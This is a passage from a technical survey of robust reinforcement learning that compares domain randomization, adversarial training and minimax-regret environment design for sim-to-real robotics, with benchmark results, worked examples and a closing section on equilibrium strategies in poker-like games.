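RAPO's error was only 0.1 cm higher than PPO's in training conditions and roughly half of PPO's in shifted ones. The errors exclude episodes that ended in a crash, which favours the methods that crashed more often, so RAPO's advantage may be larger than it appears. The crash rates are less certain. Kim and Sreenath base them on 20 episodes, although 20 episodes cannot produce rates of 12% or 16%. Zero crashes in 20 episodes is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

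The RAPO experiments scaled mass, inertia, friction and motor torque to between 0.5 and 1.5 times their normal values on four simulated walking and running robots. RAPO stayed close to PPO near the normal values and kept more of its return at the extremes. Removing either the learned temperature or the simulator weights reduced its robustness. RAPO needs more computation per step than PPO because it runs several simulators for each update. The reported sensitivity tests vary the number of simulators and samples but not the two KL budgets, so they do not show how much a larger budget would reduce nominal return.

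## Random or adversarial simulator dynamics for transfer to real robots

Most of the experiments described so far took place entirely in simulation. The most common way to prepare a policy for a real robot is domain randomization, which draws new simulator parameters at random for each training episode and maximizes the average return. The worst-case alternative lets an adversary choose the parameters.

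### Where simulators and robots differ

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2026) distinguishes the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, the difference between a policy's returns in the two. A policy can have a small performance gap despite a large reality gap if its behaviour does not depend on what the simulator gets wrong. But training can also produce behaviour that works only because of a simulator error.

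Some of the reality gap comes from the dynamics. Simulators usually treat a robot's limbs as rigid and use simplified models of contact. They rarely model the drop in battery voltage under load, which leaves a real robot with less torque when it accelerates hardest. Sensor noise depends on temperature, lighting and movement, but many simulators add the same Gaussian noise everywhere. Real motors lag behind their commands, and the manufacturer's firmware may filter those commands in undocumented ways. Simulators also tend to omit communication delays and emergency stops.

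Changing parameters can cover only part of this list, because it cannot correct errors in the simulator's equations. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, describe a 2018 project by Tan and colleagues in which randomising the dynamics was not enough to transfer a four-legged robot's gait. The team first had to improve the motor model, and then randomised what remained uncertain. In 2019, Hwangbo and colleagues replaced the motor equations with a neural network. Policies trained in the corrected simulator worked on the real robot without further training, and could get it up after a fall.

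### Four ways to choose the next training environment

After choosing a set Θ of simulator settings, the designers must still decide which setting θ the agent trains on next.

**Domain randomization** draws θ from a fixed distribution μ, usually uniform over Θ, and keeps it for the whole episode:

maximise over π:  E[ R(π, P_θ) ], with θ drawn from μ

Training across randomly sampled simulator settings optimises average-case performance. In 2017, Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector entirely on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. A year later, Peng and colleagues randomised mass, friction, damping and delays in simulation, and the resulting policy pushed objects with a real robot without further training.

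**Automatic domain randomization** starts with narrow ranges for the simulator parameters and widens them as the policy improves. OpenAI used it in 2019 to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. The objective is still an average over simulators, but their distribution changes during training. The final width of the ranges depends on how well the policy performs, not on how uncertain the designers are about the robot.

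EPOpt, which Rajeswaran and colleagues introduced, samples a batch of models, runs the policy in each, and trains only on the worst fraction α of the episodes. It therefore maximises conditional value at risk across models. It can also update the distribution of models as real data arrive.

Methods with **adversarial parameters** search for harmful simulator settings instead of sampling settings at random. In M2TD3, by Tanabe and colleagues, the value network Q(s, a, θ) takes the simulator parameters θ as an input alongside the state and action (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024, *RRLS*). The agent changes a to raise Q, while an adversary network changes θ to lower it. Because the value network learns how the return depends on θ, the adversary can move directly towards harmful settings. RARL's adversary applies forces instead of changing parameters.

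Suppose a walking robot has two gaits, and the designers try both on ten sampled floors. From the most slippery floor to the least, the fast gait earns 1, 4, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9, 10, 10 and 10. The careful gait earns 5 and 6 on the two most slippery floors and 7 on the rest.

| Criterion | Fast gait | Careful gait |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all ten floors (randomization) | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Mean over the worst five (EPOpt, α = 0.5) | 6.0 | 6.4 |
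| Mean over the worst two (EPOpt, α = 0.2) | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Worst floor (adversary) | 1 | 5 |

EPOpt favors the careful gait when α is below 0.6. A small α also makes training less efficient, because at α = 0.1 the update uses only one episode in ten. He and Xu describe both EPOpt and RARL as forms of domain randomization that optimize the lower tail of the returns instead of the mean. In Kim and Sreenath's quadrotor test, EPOpt and ordinary randomization performed about equally well.

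### How averaging can protect against every simulator in the set

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves that there is often a limit to how badly a policy trained for the average can do in one particular environment. The paper assumes a set of M simulators, one of which matches the real robot, although nobody knows which. The sim-to-real gap is the best return achievable on the real robot minus the policy's return there, so it is a form of regret.

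If some policy has a gap of at most C in every simulator, then its average gap is at most C. The randomization policy has the highest average return of all policies, so its average gap is also at most C, and its M gaps add up to at most MC. No gap can be negative, so no single gap, including the one on the real robot, can exceed MC.

It remains to find a policy with a small C. Chen and colleagues construct one that uses its experience during the episode to learn which simulator it could be in, and acts accordingly. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts H steps, the largest possible gap is H. They prove these much smaller bounds for the randomization policy, ignoring constants:

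- If any two simulators differ noticeably in at least one state and action, the gap grows only like log³ H.
- If some simulators may be nearly identical, the gap is at most D√(M³H log(MH)), where D limits how many steps the agent needs, on average, to get from any state to any other.

In *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) tighten the first bound so that it grows like log H. Under the second bound, an episode 100 times longer has a total gap about 10 times larger, so the loss per step falls by a factor of about 10. Chen and colleagues also prove that every policy, including a max-min policy, has a gap of order √(DMH) on some set of simulators, so worst-case training cannot remove the dependence on √H.

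These results require a policy with memory. An agent that sees only the current state may keep making the same mistake and lose a constant amount per step, like the coin-tossing agent without memory. Many roboticists use recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from earlier steps.

The assumption about D is harder to meet on hardware because it requires that the agent can always recover, and a robot that breaks its leg in a fall cannot get back to walking. Without this assumption, Chen and colleagues show that the gap can grow in proportion to H. Memory helps little if the agent can learn about the floor only by making a mistake that ends the episode.

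Real parameters usually vary continuously, so training almost never draws the exact values of the real robot. The bound then becomes

C / ν + Lε

where ν is the probability of drawing a simulator within distance ε of the real one, and L measures how quickly the policy's return changes between nearby simulators. This shows how excessively wide ranges can hurt. If a designer doubles the ranges of ten parameters, ν falls by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the first term grows by the same factor even if C stays the same.

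One remedy is to fit the distribution of simulator parameters to data. Fickinger and colleagues study a method that chooses the mean and spread that make a set of recorded real transitions most likely. They prove that, as the data grow, the mean converges to the true parameters and the spread shrinks to zero, so in the limit randomization becomes ordinary training in one correct simulator. The proof assumes that the simulator can reproduce the real dynamics exactly and that the data are enough to identify the true parameters.

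### Randomization and robust control in linear systems

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, compare the two approaches in a setting simple enough for precise results. The state follows

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + noise

where u is the control input, and the cost is quadratic in x and u. The designers do not know the matrices A and B, so they estimate them from N recorded experiments. They can then choose a controller in three ways:

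- **Certainty equivalence** treats the estimate as exact.
- **Domain randomization** minimises the average cost over systems drawn uniformly from a confidence region around the estimate.
- **Robust control** minimises the largest excess cost over the same region. Excess cost is measured against the best controller for each system, so this is a minimax regret objective and not the usual worst-case cost.

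With enough data, the excess cost on the true system falls at least as fast as 1/N under all three methods, but the bounds have different constants. Imagine that estimation errors can occur in d independent directions, and let λ₁, …, λ_d measure how much the error in each direction costs. The bounds are then proportional to

certainty equivalence and randomization: (λ₁ + … + λ_d) / N
robust control: d × (largest λ) / N

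With four directions and values of 9, 1, 1 and 1, the first expression is 12/N and the second is 36/N. Robust control's bound is larger because it is calculated for the case where the whole error occurs in the direction where it harms performance most. Earlier work showed that no method can improve on the first expression by more than a constant factor.

Robust control does better when data are scarce. In one of Fujinami and colleagues' examples, the state grows by a factor of 1.05 per step without control, but the designers estimate 1.01. The cost function penalises control heavily, so the certainty-equivalent controller subtracts only 4.24% of the state at each step, which would be enough if the estimate were right. On the true system, the state is multiplied by about 1.008 per step, so it grows without limit and the cost is infinite. A robust controller whose confidence region includes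 1.05 must also stabilise the true system, so it applies stronger control.

The same reasoning seems to apply to randomization, because an average that includes infinite costs is infinite. This is an extreme version of the two-route example in which ice wrecks the robot and the average-case and worst-case objectives agree. However, Fujinami and colleagues could not rule out a randomized controller that does well on most sampled systems but has a very high, finite cost near the true system. Their algorithm also omits from each update any sampled system that the current controller fails to stabilise, and they have not proved that the algorithm converges.

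| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Randomization reaches the best possible long-run rate, up to a constant | Proved |
| Robust control's excess cost falls at least as fast as 1/N | Proved; the earlier bound was 1/√N |
| Robust control's larger constant is unavoidable | Conjectured |
| Robust control can start working with less data than certainty equivalence | Supported by a proved data requirement that is often lower |
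| Randomization needs less data than certainty equivalence | Conjectured; its proved requirement is higher |

The data requirements in the last two rows are sufficient but not necessary, so comparing them does not show which method needs less data. In simulations of a system with three state variables, run over 500 random seeds, randomization and robust control both stabilized the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. As the data increased, randomization improved faster than robust control and eventually matched certainty equivalence. Randomization also beat certainty equivalence on a pendulum when data were scarce. The pendulum test did not include robust control, which is difficult to compute even for linear systems.

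### The RRLS benchmark

Zouitine and colleagues built the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (RRLS) to compare methods on the same simulated robots and parameter ranges. Their main tests vary three parameters at once on each of five robots. The ranges are wide. For example, HalfCheetah's friction coefficient, nominally 0.4, runs from 0.1 to 4.0. They trained each method ten times, then tested the policies on a grid of parameter settings, keeping each setting fixed for the whole episode. They recorded the lowest and average returns.

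The benchmark converts each return v into a score:

(v − v_TD3) / |v_M2TD3 − v_TD3|

TD3, a standard algorithm trained only in the nominal simulator, scores 0 by definition, and M2TD3 scores 1 whenever it beats TD3. The table gives averages over the five robots, with the reported spread between runs. Action mixing is Tessler and colleagues' method.

| Method | Worst-case score | Average-case score |
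|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.00 ± 1.01 | 1.00 ± 0.59 |
| Domain randomization | 0.52 ± 1.16 | 1.68 ± 0.72 |
| RARL | 0.33 ± 0.73 | −0.30 ± 0.71 |
| TD3, nominal simulator only | 0.00 ± 0.60 | 0.00 ± 0.68 |
| Action mixing | −0.58 ± 0.45 | −0.58 ± 0.15 |

Randomization achieved 0.52 times M2TD3's improvement in the worst case and 1.68 times its improvement on average. Each number is relative to M2TD3's improvement on the same measure, so the two are not comparable with each other and do not show how large the improvement was in actual return.

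The spreads in the worst-case scores are too large to support a firm ranking. On HumanoidStandup, where a robot has to get up from the floor, the spread was 3.32 for M2TD3 and 4.10 for randomization, so a difference of 1 means very little. The scores are divided by the difference between M2TD3 and TD3, which magnifies this noise when that difference is small. Without HumanoidStandup, the average worst-case score is 0.64 for randomization and 0.30 for RARL. Randomization beat RARL on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, and lost on Ant and HumanoidStandup.

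Some results on individual robots are clearer. On Ant, a four-legged robot, M2TD3's worst-case score was 1.00 ± 0.27, compared with 0.06 ± 0.16 for randomization. Randomization did better on average, scoring 1.65 ± 0.05 compared with 1.00 ± 0.11 for M2TD3. On HalfCheetah, randomization matched M2TD3 in the worst case and scored far higher on average. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that this robot is stable enough not to need worst-case training.

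The benchmark favours randomization and M2TD3 over action mixing because both trained on the same parameter ranges used in the test, whereas action mixing's adversary can only change motor commands. In the Hopper task, TD3 trained with the nominal torso mass of 3.53, above the test range's maximum of 3.0, which probably makes the other methods look better on that task.

### Evidence from physical robots

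*Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compares randomization with an adversary that can apply the same types of disturbance, within the same limits. Both can alter the robot's sensor readings, terrain map, commands, controller settings and joint torques. This makes the comparison more direct than if the adversary had different options.

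The adversary chooses at each step whether to attack, and receives a penalty λ each time it does. It is rewarded for making the robot tilt or fall, and for reducing the robot's expected return, so the game is not zero-sum. In simulation, the adversary learned not to attack on flat ground, but to attack when the robot was about to climb stairs.

The researchers then tested the trained policies on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, without an adversary, 20 times on each terrain.

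| Terrain | Successes with randomization | Successes with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 11 | 18 |
| Stairs | 9 | 17 |
| Gravel | 14 | 18 |
| Sand | 14 | 18 |
| Grass | 16 | 19 |
| Total out of 100 | 64 | 90 |

The difference on grass could easily be chance, but the overall difference is too large for that. In a separate test in which the robot had to follow a 48-second dance, the randomized policy lost its balance after 26 seconds, and the adversarially trained one finished. The adversarial policy was also slightly better at following speed commands in simulation without disturbances, so the extra robustness did not visibly reduce performance there.

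This is the strongest evidence here for using an adversary on real hardware, but it specifically supports a restrained adversary. When the adversary attacked at every step, stronger attacks produced policies that lost more performance in undisturbed simulation than policies trained with randomization did. The penalty also needed tuning, and about 0.1 worked best among values between 0.001 and 10. Adversarial training started from a trained policy, so extra training may explain part of the improvement. The success counts do not show how much results would vary between training runs.

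Such limitations are common. He and Xu graded one claim from each of 185 papers on transfer in robot learning. Only 15 papers both isolated the effect of what they transferred and reported how much the results varied, and He and Xu found no independent replication that met their definition.

Current practice still relies heavily on randomization. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained walking policies for two humanoids, the G1 and Booster T1, on a single consumer graphics card. They randomized mass, friction, controller settings, action delays and terrain, and pushed the robots at random every 5 to 10 seconds, or every 1 to 3 seconds in a harder version. Fast training is useful because engineers often discover a simulator's errors only when they try the policy on the robot, and they can then correct the simulator and retrain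 within the hour.

Adapting during deployment can recover some of the performance lost by preparing for many environments. In *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to push a box to within 3 cm of a target. One policy used only the current state. Others also received an estimate of the dynamics, which a second network inferred from recent movements. On the real arm, the state-only policy succeeded in 69% of trials, compared with 78% for the policy with the best type of estimator, which learned by predicting the next state. When the box's centre of mass also varied, the success rates were 32% and 48%.

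These results fit Chen and colleagues' argument for memory, but the type of estimator made a large difference. An estimator that learned to predict mass and friction directly achieved only 71% on the first task and 33% on the second. Another, trained through the policy's objective, achieved 78% on the first and 31% on the second, where one of its three training runs failed.

A robot can also estimate disturbances from physics. *ADAPT* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares a humanoid's momentum with what its motors and gravity should produce. The policy receives the difference as an extra input, which serves as an estimate of outside forces and modelling errors. On a G1 robot, this policy tracked speed better and drifted sideways less than one without the estimate. The robot also adjusted its posture to carry uneven hand loads that were absent from training. Lyu and colleagues argue that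 broad randomization makes policies more robust but less accurate.

### When to randomize and when to use an adversary

An adversary is more useful when every setting in the range is plausible but nobody knows how likely each one is. If the ranges are loose guesses, it will concentrate on their most extreme and perhaps impossible corners. Randomization rarely samples those corners, so it can also miss real failures there. If a robot falls only when three independent parameters are each in the worst tenth of their ranges, that combination comes up in 1 in 1,000 random draws. With six such parameters, it comes up in 1 in a million, and an adversary has a much better chance of finding it.

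He and Xu conclude that conservatism helps when the target environment is unknown and failure has serious consequences, and that it sacrifices performance unnecessarily otherwise. A simulated fall usually just ends the episode, so the agent loses only the reward it would have earned afterwards. If a real fall would destroy an expensive robot, the designers can add a penalty for that damage to the reward, which makes even an average-case policy careful. If they cannot reliably estimate the damage, they can use EPOpt or an adversary instead.

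Randomization works best with a policy that can identify the dynamics early and safely. For example, an arm pushing a box can learn from a small slip and correct its next push. But a robot stepping onto a steep, icy slope may not get a second attempt, so its policy needs to be cautious from the first step.

Randomization needs no second learner and runs easily on thousands of simulated robots in parallel. Seo and colleagues used 16,384 for their motion-tracking tasks, so a combination of randomized parameters with a 1-in-1,000 chance would appear about 16 times in each round of episodes. Adversarial training adds a second network and more settings to tune, and RARL's results in RRLS suggest that it can still perform worse on average than ordinary training. Designers can limit the extra work by training with randomization first, then adding an adversary to look for failures that random sampling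 missed.

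## Minimising worst-case regret instead of maximising worst-case return

An adversary trained only to lower the agent's return can leave the agent nothing to learn from. In the highway-merging task, the adversary's car blocked the lane, and in a maze, an adversary can wall off the goal. Designers can forbid a few such environments by hand, but this becomes impractical when the adversary controls dozens of walls. Under minimax regret, the adversary instead looks for environments in which the agent does much worse than it could have done.

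### Regret as the payoff

Regret is the policy's shortfall from the best return achievable in an environment, so the minimax regret objective is

minimise over π:  max over P in U of [ max over π′ of R(π′, P) − R(π, P) ]

Leonard Savage proposed minimising worst-case regret in 1951 as an alternative to Wald's rule of maximising worst-case return. In a maze with no path to the goal, the best possible return is zero and so is the regret, so an adversary that maximises regret gains nothing by building such a maze.

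In the two-route example, the best return is 10 on a dry road and 6 on an icy one. If the robot takes route A with probability x, its expected regret is 4(1 − x) when the road is dry and 6x when it is icy. The worst-case regret is lowest when these are equal, at x = 0.4.

| | Return, dry | Return, icy | Regret, dry | Regret, icy | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
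| Always B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A with probability 0.4 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Randomising reduces worst-case regret, although it did not improve the max-min objective. It also lowers the worst-case value from 6 to 3.6. At a 5% chance of ice, the mixed policy has an expected return of 7.4, compared with 6 for route B and 9.5 for route A.

The break-even probability of ice is also 0.4, and the adversary chooses exactly this probability at the saddle point of the regret game. Minimax regret is therefore still pessimistic, and it still does not depend on how likely ice really is.

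### PAIRED

Calculating regret requires the best achievable return in every environment, which designers rarely know. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, estimate it with a second agent. Their method, PAIRED, repeats four steps:

1. The adversary designs an environment. In the maze experiments, it places the start, the goal and up to 50 wall blocks on a 13 × 13 grid.
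2. The agent and the second agent each attempt it several times.
3. The estimated regret is the second agent's best return minus the agent's average return.
4. The adversary and the second agent train to raise this estimate, and the agent trains to lower it.

If neither agent can reach the goal, the estimated regret is zero, so the adversary needs mazes that the second agent can solve and the agent cannot. The adversary is also rewarded for starting with easy mazes, because reaching the goal on step M of at most T earns 1 − 0.9M/T. With a limit of 250 steps, the second agent earns 0.96 on a maze it solves in 10 steps and 0.64 on one it solves in 100. If the agent fails both mazes, the shorter one produces more regret. Once the agent learns to solve short mazes, the adversary has to build harder ones.

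Dennis and colleagues prove that the agent's policy minimises maximum regret if all three players are in equilibrium and the adversary and second agent are also jointly playing a best response. The joint condition is needed because an equilibrium alone can leave the agent useless in almost every maze. Suppose that both agents solve one maze perfectly and fail every other. This is an equilibrium because no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The adversary and second agent could gain only by changing together, with the adversary choosing a new maze and the second agent learning to solve it.

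A second theorem concerns tasks with a clear difference between success and failure. It has three conditions:

- Every achievable return is either a success, between S_min and S_max, or a failure, between F_min and F_max.
- Both ranges are narrower than the gap between them, S_min − F_max.
- Some single policy succeeds in every environment where success is possible.

Every minimax regret policy then succeeds wherever success is possible. In every environment, the policy in the third condition has a regret smaller than the gap, because its return falls in the same range as the best policy's return. A policy that fails in a solvable environment has a regret at least as large as the gap, so it cannot minimise worst-case regret.

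Max-min has no such property. If one policy earns 0 in both of two environments and another earns 100 in the first and −1 in the second, max-min selects the first policy. Averaging over environments can also fail. In another example from the paper, a safe policy earns 75 in each of five environments, which counts as success. Five risky policies each earn 100 in four environments and 0 in the fifth, a different one for each policy. Under any distribution over the environments, at least one risky policy has an expected return of 80 or more, so averaging never selects the safe policy.

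However, the theorem does not cover agents that randomise, because their expected return can lie between the ranges for success and failure. Such an agent can pick one of the five risky policies at random, with equal probability, and expect 80 in every environment. Its maximum regret is then 20, compared with 25 for the safe policy, so minimax regret selects this random choice even though it fails one time in five. The theorem does not strictly cover the maze reward either, where successes range from 0.1 to almost 1 and the gap between success and failure is only 0.1.

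Dennis and colleagues tested agents on human-designed mazes that the agents had never seen. The table gives success rates over 50 trials, ten for each of five training runs.

| Test maze | PAIRED | Return-minimising adversary | Randomly placed walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

In another experiment, an adversary could twist the joints of a simulated hopping robot. After the limits on the adversary's strength were removed, the return-minimising adversary drove the robot's return to zero for the rest of training, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task solvable.

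These results are now mainly of historical interest. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues note in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) that learned designers like PAIRED's tend to do worse than replay methods, which generate environments at random, estimate the agent's regret in each, and keep those with the highest estimates for training.

### Restricting the adversary to feasible environments

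Another way to deal with impossible environments is to keep the worst-case return as the objective and penalise the adversary for making the task too hard. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) defines an environment as feasible if some policy can achieve a return of at least λ in it. Its method, FARR, heavily penalises the adversary for choosing an infeasible environment. The agent then learns a max-min policy over only the feasible environments, and the designers do not need to know in advance which environments are feasible.

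In a small test called Lava World, the agent has 20 steps to find a hidden goal and loses 1 point per step. If it steps into lava, it loses 15 points and the episode ends. The adversary may put the goal in the lava. An ordinary max-min agent learns to step into the lava immediately, because it would lose 20 points by searching without finding the goal. An agent trained on random goals does the same, because most of the possible goals are in lava. With λ = −10, FARR excludes the goals in lava and the agent learns to search. Minimax regret also trains mostly on reachable goals, but its worst result on them was lower than FARR's.

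Lanier and colleagues found a similar pattern on three simulated robots, although regret or random training sometimes did almost as well as FARR. They solved the FARR, max-min and regret games with the same algorithm, so the differences should come from the objectives. But they scored every method by its worst return over feasible environments, which is what FARR optimises, so the comparison does not show which objective a designer should prefer.

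The choice of λ can also change the policy abruptly. With λ = 6, both kinds of weather in the two-route example are feasible, and FARR selects route B. With λ = 7, ice becomes infeasible because no policy can earn 7 on it. FARR then selects route A, which earns nothing on ice. Minimax regret needs no such threshold. Checking feasibility also takes a lot of computation, since FARR trains a separate agent in each candidate environment, and it finds the candidates by random search.

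### When the maximum regret cannot be reduced

Some regret comes from missing information, and training cannot remove it. The delivery robot's regret of 2.4 is an example, because the robot must commit to a route before it can see the road. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that such regret can stop an agent from learning.

The main example has two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the agent earns 1 for a correct turn and −1 for a wrong one. The best it can do is guess at random, which leaves an expected regret of 1 in each. The adversary can also choose ordinary mazes, but regret there is at most 0.9, so it keeps choosing the T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn. An agent can thus satisfy the minimax regret objective without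 ever learning to solve an ordinary maze.

Their refinement solves a series of games, starting with the usual regret game. After each game, it fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the environments the adversary chose, then starts a new regret game over the remaining environments, until none are left. Beukman and colleagues prove that each round preserves the original bound on regret and never raises the worst regret among the remaining environments.

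They tested an approximate version, ReMiDi, on a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. The agent can sometimes see which lever is correct, and the stakes are ten times higher when it can't. Guessing leaves a regret of about 19.7 when the correct lever is hidden, while regret is at most 2 when it is visible. A replay method with exact regret values trained almost entirely on hidden levers, and its agent failed even when the correct lever was visible. ReMiDi's agent guessed as well as the replay method's when the lever was hidden and was always right when it was visible. On four simulated robots, where the adversary could choose between a walking task and an unlearnable guessing task, ReMiDi's average walking scores were between 193 and 344, and the replay method's were between −50 and 126.

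Beukman and colleagues built these tests to contain irreducible regret, and they acknowledge that such regret has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. Their algorithm also requires knowledge of which observations can arise in which environments, which is rarely possible outside small simulations.

### Adding an option that nobody takes

Adding a third option can also change how minimax regret ranks the other two. Suppose the delivery robot can now take a route C, which returns 13 on a dry road and −5 on an icy one.

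| | Return, dry | Return, icy | Maximum regret without C | Maximum regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Route B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Route C | 13 | −5 | – | 11 |

Adding route C makes the robot switch its preference from B to A, even though it rejects C and the returns of A and B have not changed. The effect remains when the robot can randomise. The best mixture never uses C, but adding C raises the probability of taking A from 0.4 to 0.7. Max-min and average-case planning avoid this effect because they score each route only by its own returns.

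A defender of minimax regret can reply that route C is relevant because it shows how much more the robot could earn on a dry road. That is reasonable if C is a real option, but weaker when the extra option exists only because of how the designers happened to write the simulator, such as a shortcut that the real robot could never take.

### Goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent remains competent in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. For example, a mouse trained in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner may learn to go to the corner and ignore the cheese. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies whether a regret-maximising adversary can prevent this.

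Their first theorem concerns average-case training. It assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that training finds a policy whose average return is within ε of the highest possible. If the two goals require different behaviour in at most a fraction ε of training environments, a policy that always pursues the proxy goal can meet this standard. For example, if the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of training mazes, always running to the corner lowers the average return by at most 0.01. The same policy could lose almost all of the achievable return after deployment if the cheese is usually elsewhere. The theorem shows only that this failure is possible.

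Their second theorem states that any policy within ε of the lowest possible maximum regret is also within ε of the best return under every distribution over the same environments. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, however rare those mazes are. Max-min training does not give this guarantee when some mazes are unsolvable, because every policy has the same worst-case value in them.

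The second theorem assumes that the agent can observe which environment it is in. If it cannot, irreducible regret weakens the guarantee, by up to 2.4 for the delivery robot. The guarantee also requires that the adversary can produce the rare environments and that the reward is correct in them.

In three grid worlds, Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of training environments that distinguish the two goals, then tested the agents on environments that distinguish them.

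| Grid world | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed by domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

They compared domain randomization with a replay method and with ACCEL, which also adds slightly edited copies of the saved environments. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method learned the intended goal at a share of 1%, and some did so at lower shares. When ACCEL had the exact best return for each environment, it was robust in all three grid worlds at every nonzero share they tested, down to 1 in 100,000. In the two cheese worlds, the regret-based methods took about twice as long to train as domain randomization.

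With realistic regret estimates, every method failed once distinguishing environments became rare enough. ACCEL's worst failure was in Keys and Chests, where it did worse than domain randomization. The estimate used the highest return the agent had achieved in an environment instead of the highest possible return. The distinguishing environments had ten keys but only three chests, so the agent seldom earned a high return by luck. The estimated regret was therefore too low, and the adversary passed over the environments the agent most needed to train on. If the training distribution contained no distinguishing environments, ACCEL could succeed only when its edits could create them.

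### Better estimates of regret

Mead and colleagues found a similar bias in two common regret estimates. One measures how often the agent does better than it expected, and the other compares its best recorded return with its expected return. Both tend to give high scores to environments the agent can already solve and low scores to the hardest ones.

Their alternative, maximised negative advantage (MNA), estimates regret from opportunities that the agent had and then lost. Suppose the agent expects a return of 0.3 at the start of a maze. It wanders to a spot near the goal, where it expects 0.8, and then walks away and earns nothing. A policy that repeats the same first steps could earn 0.8 on average, so the regret is at least 0.5, ignoring discounting. MNA averages such comparisons over the whole episode.

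The bound holds only if the agent's expectations are accurate and the environment is deterministic. An overconfident agent could make an impossible maze look promising, so MNA gives a score of zero to any maze the agent has never solved. This rule also excludes solvable mazes that the agent can't solve yet, which may have the highest regret.

Mead and colleagues also introduced DEGen, in which the adversary adds each part of a maze only when the agent is about to see it, so the adversary finds out sooner which of its choices caused trouble. They tested it on mazes where the agent has to fetch a key to unlock a door, with eight training runs per method. MNA improved both the replay method and ACCEL, and DEGen with MNA did best. Its lead grew when they enlarged the training mazes from 13 × 13 to 17 × 17 and 21 × 21, because random generation rarely produces a large maze in which the key is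 necessary. DEGen takes about four times as long to train as the replay methods. It also needs to know which parts of the environment the agent can see, which is simple in a grid but much harder for a robot with a camera.

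## Unexploitable play against unknown opponents

In a game such as poker, the adversary is a real opponent, who may be an expert, a beginner or a flawed program. An agent that prepares for the best possible opponent is safe against all of them, but wins less from the weak ones than it could.

### What an equilibrium strategy guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy is the agent's side of a saddle point, so it guarantees the agent at least the value of the game on average. If the game has several equilibria, the agent can use its side of any of them. Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot (2014) explain in *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* that strategies from different equilibria still form an equilibrium together, so the agent doesn't have to guess which one its opponent is using.

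The guaranteed value can be a loss. In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, the player who acts first loses an average of 1/18 of an ante per hand at equilibrium. The guarantee also applies only to averages, so a better player can be behind for a long time through bad luck. In two-player limit Texas hold'em, a player with an advantage of a hundredth of a small bet per hand typically needs over a million hands to be 95% certain of being ahead.

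An equilibrium strategy does not adapt to the opponent's mistakes. Some mistakes, such as folding a winning hand, lose the opponent money anyway, but others lose nothing unless the agent changes its own play to exploit them.

### Rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy gains nothing from an opponent's mistakes. If a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, this strategy plays each move a third of the time and averages 0 against everyone. Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time and each other move a quarter of the time. Always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so it averages 0.25 a round. But an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every round.

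As a compromise, the agent could play paper with probability x and the equilibrium strategy otherwise. It then earns 0.25x a round from the rock-heavy opponent and loses x a round to one who always plays scissors. In the break-even formula, L is 0.25x and G is x, so

q* = 0.25x / (0.25x + x) = 0.2

for every x. If the chance of facing scissors is below 20%, the average-case objective favours always playing paper, and above 20% it favours the equilibrium. A value of x in between makes sense only if the designers want to limit the possible loss. With a limit of 0.1 a round, x is 0.1 and the gain is 0.025.

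The agent can gain more within the same limit. The mixture takes probability equally from rock and scissors, but rock protects the agent against scissors. If the agent instead leaves rock at a third and moves probability y from scissors to paper, it gains 0.5y against the rock-heavy opponent and still risks only y. A limit of 0.1 then allows a gain of 0.05.

No such improvement is possible in matching pennies, where each player has only two moves. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) considers an agent that plays the best response to its belief about the opponent with probability λ and the equilibrium strategy otherwise. The agent earns 1 − λ less than the best possible return if the belief is right, and up to 1 + λ less if it is wrong. No other strategy can reduce one of these shortfalls without increasing the other.

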